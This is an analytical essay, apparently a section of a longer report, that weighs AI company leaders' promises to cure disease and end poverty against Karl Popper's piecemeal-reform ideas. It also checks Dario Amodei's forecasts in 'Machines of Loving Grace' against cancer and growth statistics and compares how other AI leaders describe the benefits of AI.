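# Curing disease and ending poverty as AI developers' measure of beneficial AI

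## What does it mean to judge AI by the evils it removes?

The people who run frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, often describe AI's benefits as the end of particular afflictions. They say AI will cure cancer or lift billions of people out of poverty. Frontier developers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most of what they sell has little to do with medicine or poor countries. Their models write software, answer questions and do office work.

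Two recent examples come from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In September 2026 he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, as Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. Anthropic's model Claude had just found a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. In November he made a similar forecast about cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness in a video for Anthropic's roadshow, the pitch a company makes to investors before it first sells shares to the public.

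Journalists disagreed about how much Amodei had promised. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reported in its headline that the disease would be gone within a decade. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) reported a much weaker claim, that the four diseases would stop being major unsolved challenges for medicine, which could happen while they still killed people. EconoTimes also recalled that Amodei had earlier made the timetable depend on the arrival of "powerful AI", his term for AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields and running in millions of copies. He did so in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which covers growth in developing nations as well as disease.

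A promise to cure disease or end poverty has a negative framing, because it names evils to remove without describing the good society that is supposed to follow. The framing is appealing because almost everyone agrees that evils such as cancer are bad. It is less clear whether it helps anyone decide what a company should build, or tell when the company has failed. The philosopher Karl Popper defended this way of setting goals in the 1940s, and his reasons are specific enough to turn into tests.

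### Popper's rule

Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian philosopher of science, wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* while teaching in New Zealand. He called it and a companion work his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. In the ninth chapter, Popper (1945) contrasted two ways of reforming a society. Utopian engineering starts from a plan of the ideal society and rebuilds everything to fit. Piecemeal engineering starts from the worst evil at hand and changes one institution, such as health insurance, the courts or the schools, to relieve it. Popper thought the utopian method produces a hell even when people have the best intentions of making heaven on earth.

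Popper turned the preference into a rule in "Utopia and Violence", an address he gave in Brussels in June 1947. He argued that reformers should seek "the elimination of concrete evils" and not "the realization of abstract goods". For example, he advised fighting poverty by guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, and fighting epidemics by building hospitals and medical schools. He left happiness to private life. On the surface, Amodei's list of four diseases is the sort of programme that Popper recommended.

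The rule allows reformers to have ambitions and ideals. Popper noted that people had once declared it impossible to suppress crime within a state, and that institutions had since managed it. In an earlier lecture, "Ideal and reality in society" (1940), which leontrolski (2022) reproduces for programmers in *Karl Popper on rewrites*, he allowed that a piecemeal politician may have a blueprint of the perfect society in mind. So whether a chief executive is a utopian depends on which problem they work on and how, not on whether they promise to end cancer or daydream about a transformed humanity.

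Popper argued that nobody can report on an ideal society, because nobody has lived in one, and that science cannot settle which ideal to prefer. Two groups with rival blueprints therefore disagree roughly as two religions do. Building a utopia also takes a long time, and the plan makes sense only if the goal stays fixed, so whoever is in charge has to silence the rival group and eventually the doubters on their own side. By contrast, people who suffer misery can describe it to everyone else. In the 1940 lecture, Popper added that the rest of us would have to admit that we would not want to change places with them. He concluded that people agree more easily on evils than on ideals, and that a reform they agree on needs less force.

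Piecemeal reform is also easier to check. A reformer who changes one institution at a time has some chance of seeing what each change did, which is impossible when twenty change at once. Authoritarian planners find it even harder to learn the effects of their changes because few people dare to complain to them. Popper modeled his approach on science, whose whole secret, he thought, is a readiness to learn from mistakes.

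Checking only helps, though, if people measure the right thing. In *We can work it out*, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) recounts that in 1957 Nikita Khrushchev demanded to know why Soviet chandeliers had become so heavy that they threatened to pull out of the ceiling. They were heavy because planners judged success by how much raw material factories used. Judging AI's contribution to medicine by the number of candidate molecules it proposes, rather than the number of patients who recover, would be the same mistake.

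Small reforms are also easier to undo. Popper argued that if a new insurance scheme fails, the damage is modest and readjustment is not very hard. He compared the reformer to a manufacturer who builds and adjusts a model of a new engine before putting it into production, rather than relying on a drawing alone. A grand plan becomes harder to correct after people have made great sacrifices for it, because powerful interests come to depend on its success.

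Popper's remaining reason is moral. He argued that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations". All generations are transient, so he held that none is merely a means to the next, however much happiness is on offer and however many future people would enjoy it. This reason rests on a view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as negative utilitarianism. On this view, suffering makes a direct appeal for help, and there is no similar call to make a contented person happier. Many people reject that asymmetry. Someone who thinks that enough future happiness can justify present losses will reject Popper's moral reason but can still accept his other reasons, which concern knowledge and error.

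Alexander accepts much of the case against utopian engineering but thinks Popper posed a false choice. When solving one problem makes another better or worse, he argues, it is rational to look for a package of changes that improves the whole set. He borrows a picture from evolutionary biology, a landscape whose height represents how well a society is doing. Reformers who only ever take the next small step uphill may end up on a low peak with a much higher one across the valley. Disease and poverty seem to be linked problems of this kind, since illness pushes families into poverty and poor families get worse treatment. Alexander's correction seems fair, and it means that a company is not utopian merely because it works on several linked evils together. But it does not justify trying to rebuild everything, since Alexander takes the Soviet record as good evidence that planners cannot get the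 knowledge they would need.

### Four tests for a promise about AI

Popper was writing about governments, so his reasons need some translation before they fit a company.

**Is the evil identifiable now?** An evil is identifiable if we can say who suffers from it and what would count as its absence. Cancer meets this test, but "human limitation" does not, because it is unclear who suffers from it or when they would be free of it.

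**Are the means direct?** Popper insisted on direct means. By an indirect method he meant working towards a wholly good society in the expectation that it would take care of disease along the way. He counted a medical school as direct, even though it trains people who will treat patients years later. This test is harder to apply to a frontier developer, which proposes to fight disease by building a general-purpose intelligence that will, among many other things, speed up research. Being several steps from the patient does not make that plan indirect in Popper's sense.

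So it makes sense to ask how many of the steps between the company's work and the patient are already in place, and whether the cure has to wait for everything else to change first. Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease* (2026) that pharmaceutical executives argue AI cannot bypass lengthy drug development, clinical trials and regulatory approval. A developer that pays for trials is using more direct means than one that trains a larger model and leaves the trials to others.

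**Can anyone correct the effort?** In politics, Popper's answer was elections. He wanted to ask how to stop bad or incompetent rulers from doing too much damage, rather than who should rule. But the public cannot vote out a company's chief executive. Jeremy Shearmur (2023) objects that *The Open Society* pays too little attention to institutions even for governments, and Popper offered less guidance on companies. Anyone applying this test therefore has to say who would find out that the effort was going wrong, and whether they could stop it. Directors, regulators, courts and customers are the obvious candidates. Correction also depends on whether the effects can be reversed. A company can switch off a tool for designing drugs, but it cannot recall a model that others have already downloaded, or restore an occupation that has disappeared.

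**Who bears the harms?** Popper would object to asking people to accept losing their jobs to AI, or the risk of accidents and misuse, so that their grandchildren will be healthy. But his view does not necessarily favour going slowly, because it gives a patient who will die of cancer in 2030, who also belongs to the present generation, as strong a claim as anyone.

Popper left the pursuit of happiness to private endeavour, so a private company could argue that his standard doesn't apply to it. That argument is reasonable from a headphone maker, but less convincing from a frontier AI developer whose chief executive, like Amodei, expects AI to change medicine, economic development and government, because people will have to live with those changes whether or not they buy the product.

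### Three accounts of what the promise does

A promise could shape what a company does, or have no effect on anyone's behaviour, whether or not it passes all four tests. The practical effect of promising cures and prosperity is therefore a separate, empirical question, and there are three main accounts of it.

On the constraint account, the promise limits what developers do and gives others a standard to hold them to. On the legitimacy account, its main use is to win public trust, investment and freedom to operate. On the concealment account, talk of cures draws attention away from larger plans to change human beings, the economy or political power. These plans might include enhancement, which means improving a human capacity beyond normal health rather than treating illness.

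All three are consistent with leaders often talking about cancer, but they differ on details that outsiders can at least sometimes observe.

| | If the constraint account is right | If the legitimacy account is right | If the concealment account is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | Money and computing power go to disease and poverty even where the return is poor | Health and poverty projects are visible but small beside the main business | Larger plans get much more money than their place in public statements would suggest |
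| Timing | Dates come with the promise, and progress reports follow, including bad ones | Promises cluster around share sales, hearings and scandals | Cures come up when the larger plans attract criticism |
| Audience | Staff, investors, regulators and patients all hear the same commitment | The people whose approval the company needs hear it most | The public hears about cures, and insiders hear about the larger plans |
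| Wording | Claims are specific enough to fail and do not drift | Claims are bold in speeches and cautious in legal documents | "Disease" stretches to cover enhancement, and "poverty" to cover a redesigned economy |

The spending row is the best check on the constraint account, because a company gives up much more by spending than by talking. But low spending on cures would not help distinguish legitimacy from concealment. Comparing what leaders tell different audiences is more useful for that. If they discuss enhancement and a reorganised economy as openly with the public as with investors, they don't have much left to conceal, although the promise of cures may still be winning them a good deal of trust.

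Timing is the weakest of the four. A company about to sell shares talks more about everything, so more talk about curing cancer proves little. Timing would be meaningful evidence only if cures took up a larger share of what the company's leaders said at such moments. The wording row also needs care, because lawyers make companies write cautiously in documents such as the S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Some gap between a speech and an S-1 is therefore normal. A gap would count for more if the company had left the promise out of the S-1 or contradicted it there.

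Amodei's November video gives some support to both accounts, which shows how little a single episode can settle. He was addressing investors just before a share sale, which fits the legitimacy account. But he also named four diseases, set a limit of under ten years, and linked the forecast to the company's responsibility. His listeners had money at stake and a reason to remember what he said, so this is some evidence for the constraint account.

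The three accounts are compatible, and none of them requires bad faith. A company may make a promise to win trust, and its employees or journalists may then hold it to that promise. A leader can sincerely want to cure Alzheimer's disease, benefit from saying so, and, by saying so, lead the public to think less about what else the technology would change. How much each account explains may also differ between companies, so evidence about Anthropic does not settle the question for Meta or xAI.

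## What does "Machines of Loving Grace" promise, and what does it disclaim?

*Machines of Loving Grace* is a good place to see what an AI leader has promised, because Amodei attaches numbers to several of his claims and gives reasons for them. Fast Company's *Smart look at our AI Future by Anthropic CEO, Dario Amodei* (2024) recommended the essay on these grounds and criticized most talk about advanced AI, hopeful or gloomy, as vague and abstract.

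The essay makes forecasts rather than promises. Amodei describes what could happen in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, if everything goes right. He doesn't commit Anthropic to spend anything or deliver any particular cure. He thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

### Why he usually talks about risks

Amodei begins by explaining why he and Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits. He thinks Anthropic can make more difference by focusing on risks, because market forces will deliver the basic technology and many of its benefits whatever the company does, while the risks depend heavily on what people do about them. He also worries about looking like a propagandist, since a company that dwells on benefits can seem to be distracting people from the downsides. He dislikes grandiosity and complains of AI leaders who talk like prophets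 leading their people to salvation. He also wants to avoid "sci-fi" baggage such as uploaded minds and space exploration, which he thinks makes people take the claims less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable.

The worry about propaganda proved well founded. By August 2026, Amodei himself was calling the line that AI will cure cancer a cliché, according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*.

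Amodei says markets will deliver many of the benefits, but not all of them, and later in the essay he says that very fast growth in poor countries does not happen by default. His leverage argument therefore implies, though he doesn't say so, that a company's choices should matter more for poverty than for cures that rich patients will pay for anyway.

Amodei expected some readers to find his vision too tame. In a footnote he tells them to "touch grass", internet slang for spending more time in the real world, and argues that tameness is good for society. He says people can handle only so much change at once, and the pace he describes is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence. He also thinks biology could speed up by more than he forecasts. By the footnote's reasoning, society might struggle to cope if that happened.

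### From intelligence to biology

Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, could work on a task for weeks without supervision, direct laboratory equipment through a computer, and think at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls millions of running copies of it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

He rejects two simple answers to how much such a country would speed things up. One is the Singularity, in which AI improves itself and solves almost every problem within days. He argues that this can't be right because experiments and hardware take time. The other is that data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that extra intelligence would add very little. He finds this equally implausible, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster.

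To find the truth in between, he borrows an idea from economics. The marginal return to labour is the extra output from one more worker when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with this task, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful? He lists five things that might:

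- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories, but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Even a vastly better computer could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead.
- Constraints from humans, including laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments.
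- Physical laws, such as the minimum energy that a computation needs.

Most of these limits should loosen with time, in his view. For example, AI might develop laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments.

Amodei thinks the main limits in biology are data, speed and complexity. Many biologists therefore doubt that AI can do much for them, because it can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. He answers that he is imagining a virtual biologist rather than a tool for analysing data. It would design experiments and run them, either by controlling robots or by directing people, as the head of a laboratory directs graduate students.

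He argues from the history of biology that more biologists of this kind would help. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes generally. Successful projects were also often small and unfashionable. He concludes that ingenuity has been scarce, and that much more of it could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold.

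This is reasonable evidence, though weaker than it looks. The same people might succeed repeatedly because their first success brought them better laboratories and more money. Even if ingenuity was the scarce input for the last fifty discoveries, something else might run short soon after ingenuity became abundant.

A tenfold speed-up would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". He doesn't predict a hundredfold speed-up, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time. Fitting a century into one year would require too many things to work on the first try.

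Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, connects this estimate to Amdahl's law, a rule about splitting a job among processors. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence and N processors split the rest, the job runs 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast. Adding processors can never raise the speed-up above 1/s, so a tenfold ceiling means that a tenth of the work is sequential. In Liang's model the sequential part is human judgement, because people have to specify and check whatever is new to the AI. Amodei's virtual biologist would supply that judgement itself, and Liang leaves such autonomous AI outside the model. Amdahl's formula therefore fits Amodei's forecast better than Liang's explanation of the sequential part does.

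Even the algebra fits only partly. Amodei says he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. If a tenth of the work were always sequential, 1,000 years of progress would take at least a century. He must be assuming something else, and he does mention an unavoidable constant delay, because a certain number of rounds of experiments would take several years however many projects ran side by side. That is plausible if most discoveries are independent, as he believes from his experience as a biologist, but much less so if the tools of the 2080s depend on those of the 2060s, which depend on earlier ones in turn.

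McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to the essay, gives more weight to the limits of laboratory work. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day. Nobody can reliably predict whether bacteria will make a working protein from a given plant gene without trying it. McCarty also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose group spent six months discovering that a chemical leaching from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an unexpected oily residue. McCarty expects AI to accelerate biology, but thinks researchers first need faster experiments and better measurements to train it on.

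Amodei treats AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as proof in a narrow domain that AI can outdo decades of human effort. Transformer points out that AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a large, clean collection of structures that biologists had already measured, and that no such collection exists for cancer. This doesn't refute Amodei, because a virtual biologist could gather the missing data. But it could do so only as fast as experiments on cells and mice allow, which makes the five-year end of his range hard to believe for diseases that develop slowly.

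### Can trials keep up?

New treatments also have to go through clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a huge study to detect so small a benefit. When something works very well, approval is much quicker, as with the nine months it took for the COVID vaccines. He thinks a pace of about a year per drug is achievable.

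Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* replies to a later interview in which Amodei repeated the one-year figure. Teslo argues that he conflates a drug's chance of success with the time a trial takes. In osteoporosis, which weakens bones, researchers have an unusually good animal model, and 83.7% of late-stage trials succeed, against about 58% across all diseases. Yet these trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because fractures are infrequent and researchers need to observe enough of them. The cost of $500 million to $1 billion has driven investors away, and only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

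Amodei has a partial answer. His argument was about how well a drug works, as well as how likely it is to work at all, and researchers could use fewer patients to show that a drug works if it prevented nearly every fracture. Teslo acknowledges that researchers sometimes stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. But they can't show that a drug prevents an illness until enough time has passed for untreated patients to fall ill. This is a serious problem for Alzheimer's disease, which Amodei expects to be prevented rather than reversed.

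In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline, and he asked for reforms. At that pace, a drug that entered the pipeline four years after powerful AI arrived would come out after his ten-year window had ended.

### The disease forecasts

Amodei warns that he used no rigorous method to make his medical forecasts and that they will almost certainly be wrong in the details. They are still more specific than a promise to "cure disease", partly because he says what might remain uncured.

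| Affliction | Forecast for 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | What might remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving strains, such as drug-resistant infections in hospitals |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases both down by 95% or more | Rare, difficult cancers |
| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and gene editing may cure most existing cases | Conditions that affect a large share of the body's cells |
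| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Damage that patients have already suffered |
| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune disease | Better treatment, with no figure given | Not stated |
| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most of it, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | Perhaps conditions tied to the structure of the brain, such as psychopathy |

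He also forecasts a doubled human lifespan and much more control over our bodies and moods, which go beyond treating illness.

Cancer is the only disease on the list with a percentage attached, so it is the easiest to check. Amodei reasons that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year for the last few decades, which puts us on track to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that pace, the death rate would fall by about 87% in 100 years (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13), which is enough for "most cancer". A 95% drop would take about 148 years, or a fall of nearly 3% a year for a century. If AI delivered only 50 years of progress, the low end of Amodei's range, the drop would be about 64%.

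Amodei's figure of 2% a year is generous. The US cancer death rate fell by 34% between 1991 and 2023, or about 1.3% a year, according to *Cancer Statistics 2026* (Siegel, 2026). At that rate, it would fall by 73% over a century. His figure does match the faster decline from 2015 to 2019, which was 2.1% a year according to AuntMinnie's *NCI reports downward trend in U.S. cancer deaths*. Worldwide, the age-adjusted death rate fell more slowly, by 23.9% between 1990 and 2023, or about 0.8% a year, according to *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990–2023*. In lower-middle-income countries, it rose by 16.6%.

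His forecast for new cases has even less support from past trends. Siegel shows the rate of new cancers in the United States rising by about 0.2% a year from 2012 to 2022. Part of the fall in deaths came from people quitting smoking, and because only 11% of Americans still smoke, further quitting would prevent fewer deaths.

A 95% drop is still possible, because a new kind of treatment can break a trend. Siegel reports that five-year survival for one form of leukaemia rose from 22% in the mid-1970s to 70% after a new class of drugs arrived. But the forecast then depends on AI finding many more treatments as good as that one, and the claim that we are already on track does little to support it.

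### The poverty forecasts

Amodei recognises that inventing a cure doesn't get it to everyone who needs it. He writes that we should see it as a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI, and suggests aiming for a developing world that is by then healthier than rich countries are today. His reasons are that vaccination campaigns eliminated smallpox, that polio and guinea worm are nearly gone, and that a one-time malaria vaccine would be far easier to distribute than repeated treatment.

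He is more tentative about income. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in developing countries, half from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. Several East Asian economies once sustained growth of about 10% a year, half that rate.

Amodei says 20% annual GDP growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per head in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 a head, ten years at that rate gives about $12,400, close to China's level of roughly $13,000. Five years gives only about $5,000, so the short end of his range is wrong. The ten-year figure also assumes a constant population. If total GDP grows by 20% a year and population grows by 2.5%, GDP per head reaches only about $9,700 after ten years.

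Amodei adds that much of the rest of the developing world would rise above the current US level, which he puts at about $75,000 a head. Ten years of 20% annual growth multiplies income by 6.2, so a country would have to start at about $12,100 to reach that level. India, at roughly $2,700, would reach about $16,700. That would transform the lives of more than a billion people, but it is less than a quarter of the US level.

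The errors in the cancer calculation and both growth calculations all make the result better than Amodei's own assumptions imply, though a dream scenario doesn't need to be accurate to the nearest thousand dollars. His conclusion speaks of lifting billions of people out of poverty, but he doesn't forecast how many would remain poor.

### Where the confidence runs out

Amodei calls the compressed 21st century his basic prediction for biology, and he extends it to mental illness for the same reasons. He says he is less confident about poverty, because economies are complex and depend on what people do, and because corruption and poverty reinforce each other. He is optimistic about getting medicines to poor countries, and hopeful "though not confident" about their economic growth.

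Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to advance democracy and peace in the way he thinks it will advance health, since it can help both sides of a conflict. He wants democracies to stay ahead in AI, but says their triumph may not be likely. He admits that his hopes for fairer courts and better public services may be "unrealistically utopian".

He offers hardly any forecast about work because he finds it harder to predict than the other subjects, though he says he is not necessarily more pessimistic about it. In the long run, he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that the present economic system stops making sense. He thinks a universal basic income might be a small part of the answer, but that nobody has done a good job of envisioning the rest.

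Amodei's confidence depends more on how many people would have to cooperate than on whether the goal is to remove an evil or build a good society. Popper would have expected more confidence about removing evils, which partly explains Amodei's forecasts. But war is as definite an evil as cancer, and he makes no confident forecast about it. Unlike curing cancer, preventing war depends on governments that can change their strategies when a rival has better AI.

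### An inspiring vision without a utopia

Amodei writes in the essay that even if his hopes for poor countries come true, "it won't be a perfect world", and he expects the poorest to lag behind the rich for at least some years. He doesn't know whether the world he describes is realistic. He also thinks it is dangerous to see companies as shaping the world by themselves, or to talk about practical technical goals in religious terms.

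But Amodei also says that people need an inspiring vision, not just "a plan to fight fires". He took his title from a Richard Brautigan poem about a world where machines watch over everyone, and he ends by calling the future he envisions "a thing of transcendent beauty". In 2026, he explained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he had wanted to give people something inspiring to fight for.

These two attitudes are more compatible than they first appear. The fires in that phrase are the dangers of AI, and ending disease is a large part of what is supposed to inspire people, so he isn't dismissing it as too small a goal. He argues much as Popper did, from an evil that everyone recognises, when he says it is easy to make the case that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases.

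But Amodei moves on from the sick child to the equal rights of all children, then to a common effort to save them, and eventually to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values, with a passing comparison to the utopian society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. He describes this destination as almost inevitable, while conceding that not everyone will share the values behind it. He also looks forward to seeing long-held ideals come true "all at once", the kind of change that Popper thought nobody could learn from. Amodei accepts that any new economic arrangement would need a lot of iteration and experimentation, but he doesn't explain how there would be time for that if medicine, government and the incomes of billions of people were all changing within the same ten years.

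Amodei disclaims perfection, certainty and the role of prophet, but he still hopes to see a whole society remade within a decade. He proposes no central blueprint and doesn't think governments should hand economic policy over to an AI, so he is not a utopian planner in Popper's sense. He leaves open who could slow the process down if the early changes went badly.

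## Do other AI leaders make the same promise?

Other AI leaders make parts of Amodei's promise, but he is mostly alone in combining named diseases, poverty and warnings against utopia. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts as much weight on disease but readily describes a golden age. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta treat disease as one good cause among many and spend more time on what people will gain. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, explicitly promises to end poverty, while most of the others talk about prosperity in general.

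Altman has written the most. He published "The Intelligence Age" in September 2024, a few weeks before *Machines of Loving Grace*. He followed it with two short posts on his blog, "Three Observations" and "Abundant Intelligence" (Altman, 2025). *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, is a longer account of the coming decade. His main statement of 2026 is *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), a plan he wrote with OpenAI's chief scientist. It compares AI to electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s.

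Zuckerberg has signed two Meta letters about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability: *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) and *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026). In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, explained what he wants it to build. For Hassabis and Musk, the table below uses remarks from interviews and stage appearances in 2025. All of these statements were made for the public, so they are better evidence of how the leaders want people to see AI than of what they discuss at work.

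| Text | Afflictions | Good things | Disclaimer of utopia | Timetable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and DeepMind at their founding | None by name | Benefit to all humanity; solutions to "everything else" | None | None |
| Altman, "The Intelligence Age" (2024) | Climate change | A space colony, all of physics | None, though he says the story won't be entirely positive | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" |
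| Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) | Disease, in passing | Abundant intelligence and energy, space colonies, brain-computer interfaces | None, though he expects gradual change and lost jobs | Robots in 2027, abundance in the 2030s |
| Altman, "Abundant Intelligence" (2025) | Cancer | A tutor for every student | None | None for the cure |
| Altman and Pachocki (2026) | None among their three main goals | A personal AI for everyone, a faster-growing economy | They reject automating everything | AI does much of OpenAI's research by March 2028 |
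| Hassabis, interviews (2025) | Disease | "Radical abundance", new energy sources, travel to the stars | None | Disease perhaps within a decade or so |
| Meta, *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) | None | Personal empowerment, creativity, friendship | None, though each person sets their own goals | The rest of this decade is "decisive" |
| Meta, *The Future is for Everyone* (2026) | All diseases | Personal agents, tutors, inventions, new businesses | Indirect: no single answer to what the best life is | Disease "much sooner" than 2100 |
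| Suleyman (2025) | No disease by name; scarce and dirty energy | AI companions, expert medical care everywhere | Partial: he rejects "boom and doom" | Medical superintelligence in a few years, clean energy before 2040 |
| Musk, on stage (2025) | Poverty | Optional work, abundance | None | 10 to 20 years for optional work |

### Disease as an example

Altman mentions disease often but briefly. In "Three Observations" he imagines a world where we cure all diseases, have more time with our families and can fully use our creative potential. In "The Gentle Singularity" he says that people still die of disease, that we still can't easily go to space and that we don't understand much of the universe. He gives disease no priority over the other two.

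Altman does have a theory of how the cures would arrive. He thinks intelligence and energy have long been the fundamental limits on human progress, and that with plenty of both, plus good governance, we could in theory have anything else. In his account, AI speeds up AI research, and people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. Those robots then run the mines, trucks and factories that produce more robots and data centres. Eventually the cost of intelligence falls close to the cost of the electricity it uses.

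Medicine is one of many things that would benefit. Altman doesn't explain how much of this has to happen before patients see a cure, so his account is harder to judge by Popper's test of direct means than Amodei's, which at least describes the work a virtual biologist would do.

Altman made his best-known remark about cancer in "Abundant Intelligence", in September 2025. If AI stays on its expected path, he wrote, then maybe ten gigawatts of computing power could figure out how to cure cancer, or provide a personal tutor for every student. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Nobody wants to choose between the two, he continued, "so let's go build". He was using the possibility of a cure to argue for building data centres. He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, though he expected it to take years to reach that rate. But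 he didn't say that OpenAI would reserve any of this computing power for cancer, or explain why ten gigawatts would be the right amount.

More recently, Altman's example was a much milder illness, the common cold. On a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z in December 2026, he predicted a cure for it, along with nanobots and a space elevator, as Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. He was giving examples of discoveries that people had thought impossible. The cold is a good example of that, but it isn't the worst evil at hand, which is where Popper thought reformers should start.

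Zuckerberg named no disease in his 2025 letter. In the 2026 letter, he recalls that he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, began their philanthropic work with the goal of helping scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century. He now expects this to be possible much sooner, and points to the open-source models of cells and proteins that their research organisation, Biohub, has released. He also suggests that ordinary users might matter to medicine because there are many rare conditions and everyone's biology is different, so patients who take part directly could help researchers develop personalised therapies and speed up trials. That idea is more specific than anything in Altman's essays. However, it appears in a list of ways that Meta is building personal superintelligence, which is odd because Biohub is the couple's philanthropy and not a Meta product.

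PPC Land, a news site about the advertising industry, counted the words in this letter. Out of 6,542 words, "people" appeared 57 times, "superintelligence" 55 times and the phrase "balance of power" 23 times. "Disease" and "diseases" together appeared four times. Word counts are a crude measure of emphasis, and this is one text by one leader, but a reader of the whole letter would probably also conclude that Zuckerberg is mainly concerned with who controls AI.

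Suleyman comes closest to Popper's language. He says that Microsoft is building superintelligence "to solve real concrete problems" and wants the benefits to be tangible and specific. His medical example is MAI-DxO, which correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for the best human doctors. He doesn't name any disease that he expects AI to end. He promises expert diagnosis and treatment everywhere, which would save many lives, but better diagnosis doesn't do much for patients whose diseases have no treatment.

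Among AI leaders, Hassabis most resembles Amodei on this subject. He told CBS's *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that the end of disease was within reach, maybe within the next decade or so. In *Wired* that June, he described disease as one of the "root-node" problems, whose solutions open the way to solving many others. This gives him a reason to put disease near the top of the list, whereas Altman has none.

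### Poverty and abundance

The word "poverty" doesn't appear in *The Gentle Singularity*, "Abundant Intelligence", either of Zuckerberg's letters or Suleyman's essay. The writers all expect people to get richer, and several say everyone should share in the gains. But they write of prosperity or abundance, and say little about today's poorest people.

OpenAI makes a similar promise in the five principles behind its public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026). One of them is "universal prosperity", which it defines as a future where everyone can have an excellent life. This goes much further than ending poverty, since someone can be well above any poverty line without having an excellent life. It is also harder to check, because people disagree about what makes a life excellent.

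Suleyman cites Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's hope that AI will raise global GDP growth to 10% a year, which would double the world economy about every seven years. But the world could reach 10% with most of the new income going to countries that are already rich, whereas Amodei's "dream scenario" was about developing countries.

Zuckerberg promises access to AI, with free versions of Meta's AI for billions of people and an auction for anyone who wants to pay for more computing power. He says the auction will direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But an auction measures what people are willing and able to pay, so a rich hobbyist could outbid a poor farmer whose need is far greater. PPC Land similarly criticizes Zuckerberg for comparing a world where one person has superintelligence with a world where everyone has it, while skipping the case where everyone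 has some but a few have far more.

Musk is the exception. At an investment forum in Washington in November 2025, he said that AI and humanoid robots would eliminate poverty, that work would become optional within 10 to 20 years, and that money would eventually stop mattering. He recommended Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which Amodei also mentions, as a picture of a good future with AI. The boldest promise about poverty is therefore part of a prediction that the present economy will end. If people must wait for money to become irrelevant before poverty ends, the promise is much closer to Popper's indirect method than a minimum income is.

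Other leaders probably use vaguer language partly because of their audience. Most of them are writing for people in rich countries who worry about losing their jobs, and a promise of "prosperity" addresses that worry better than a promise to end extreme poverty. They may also be cautious, since even Amodei was much less sure about poverty than about disease.

### Goods without a blueprint

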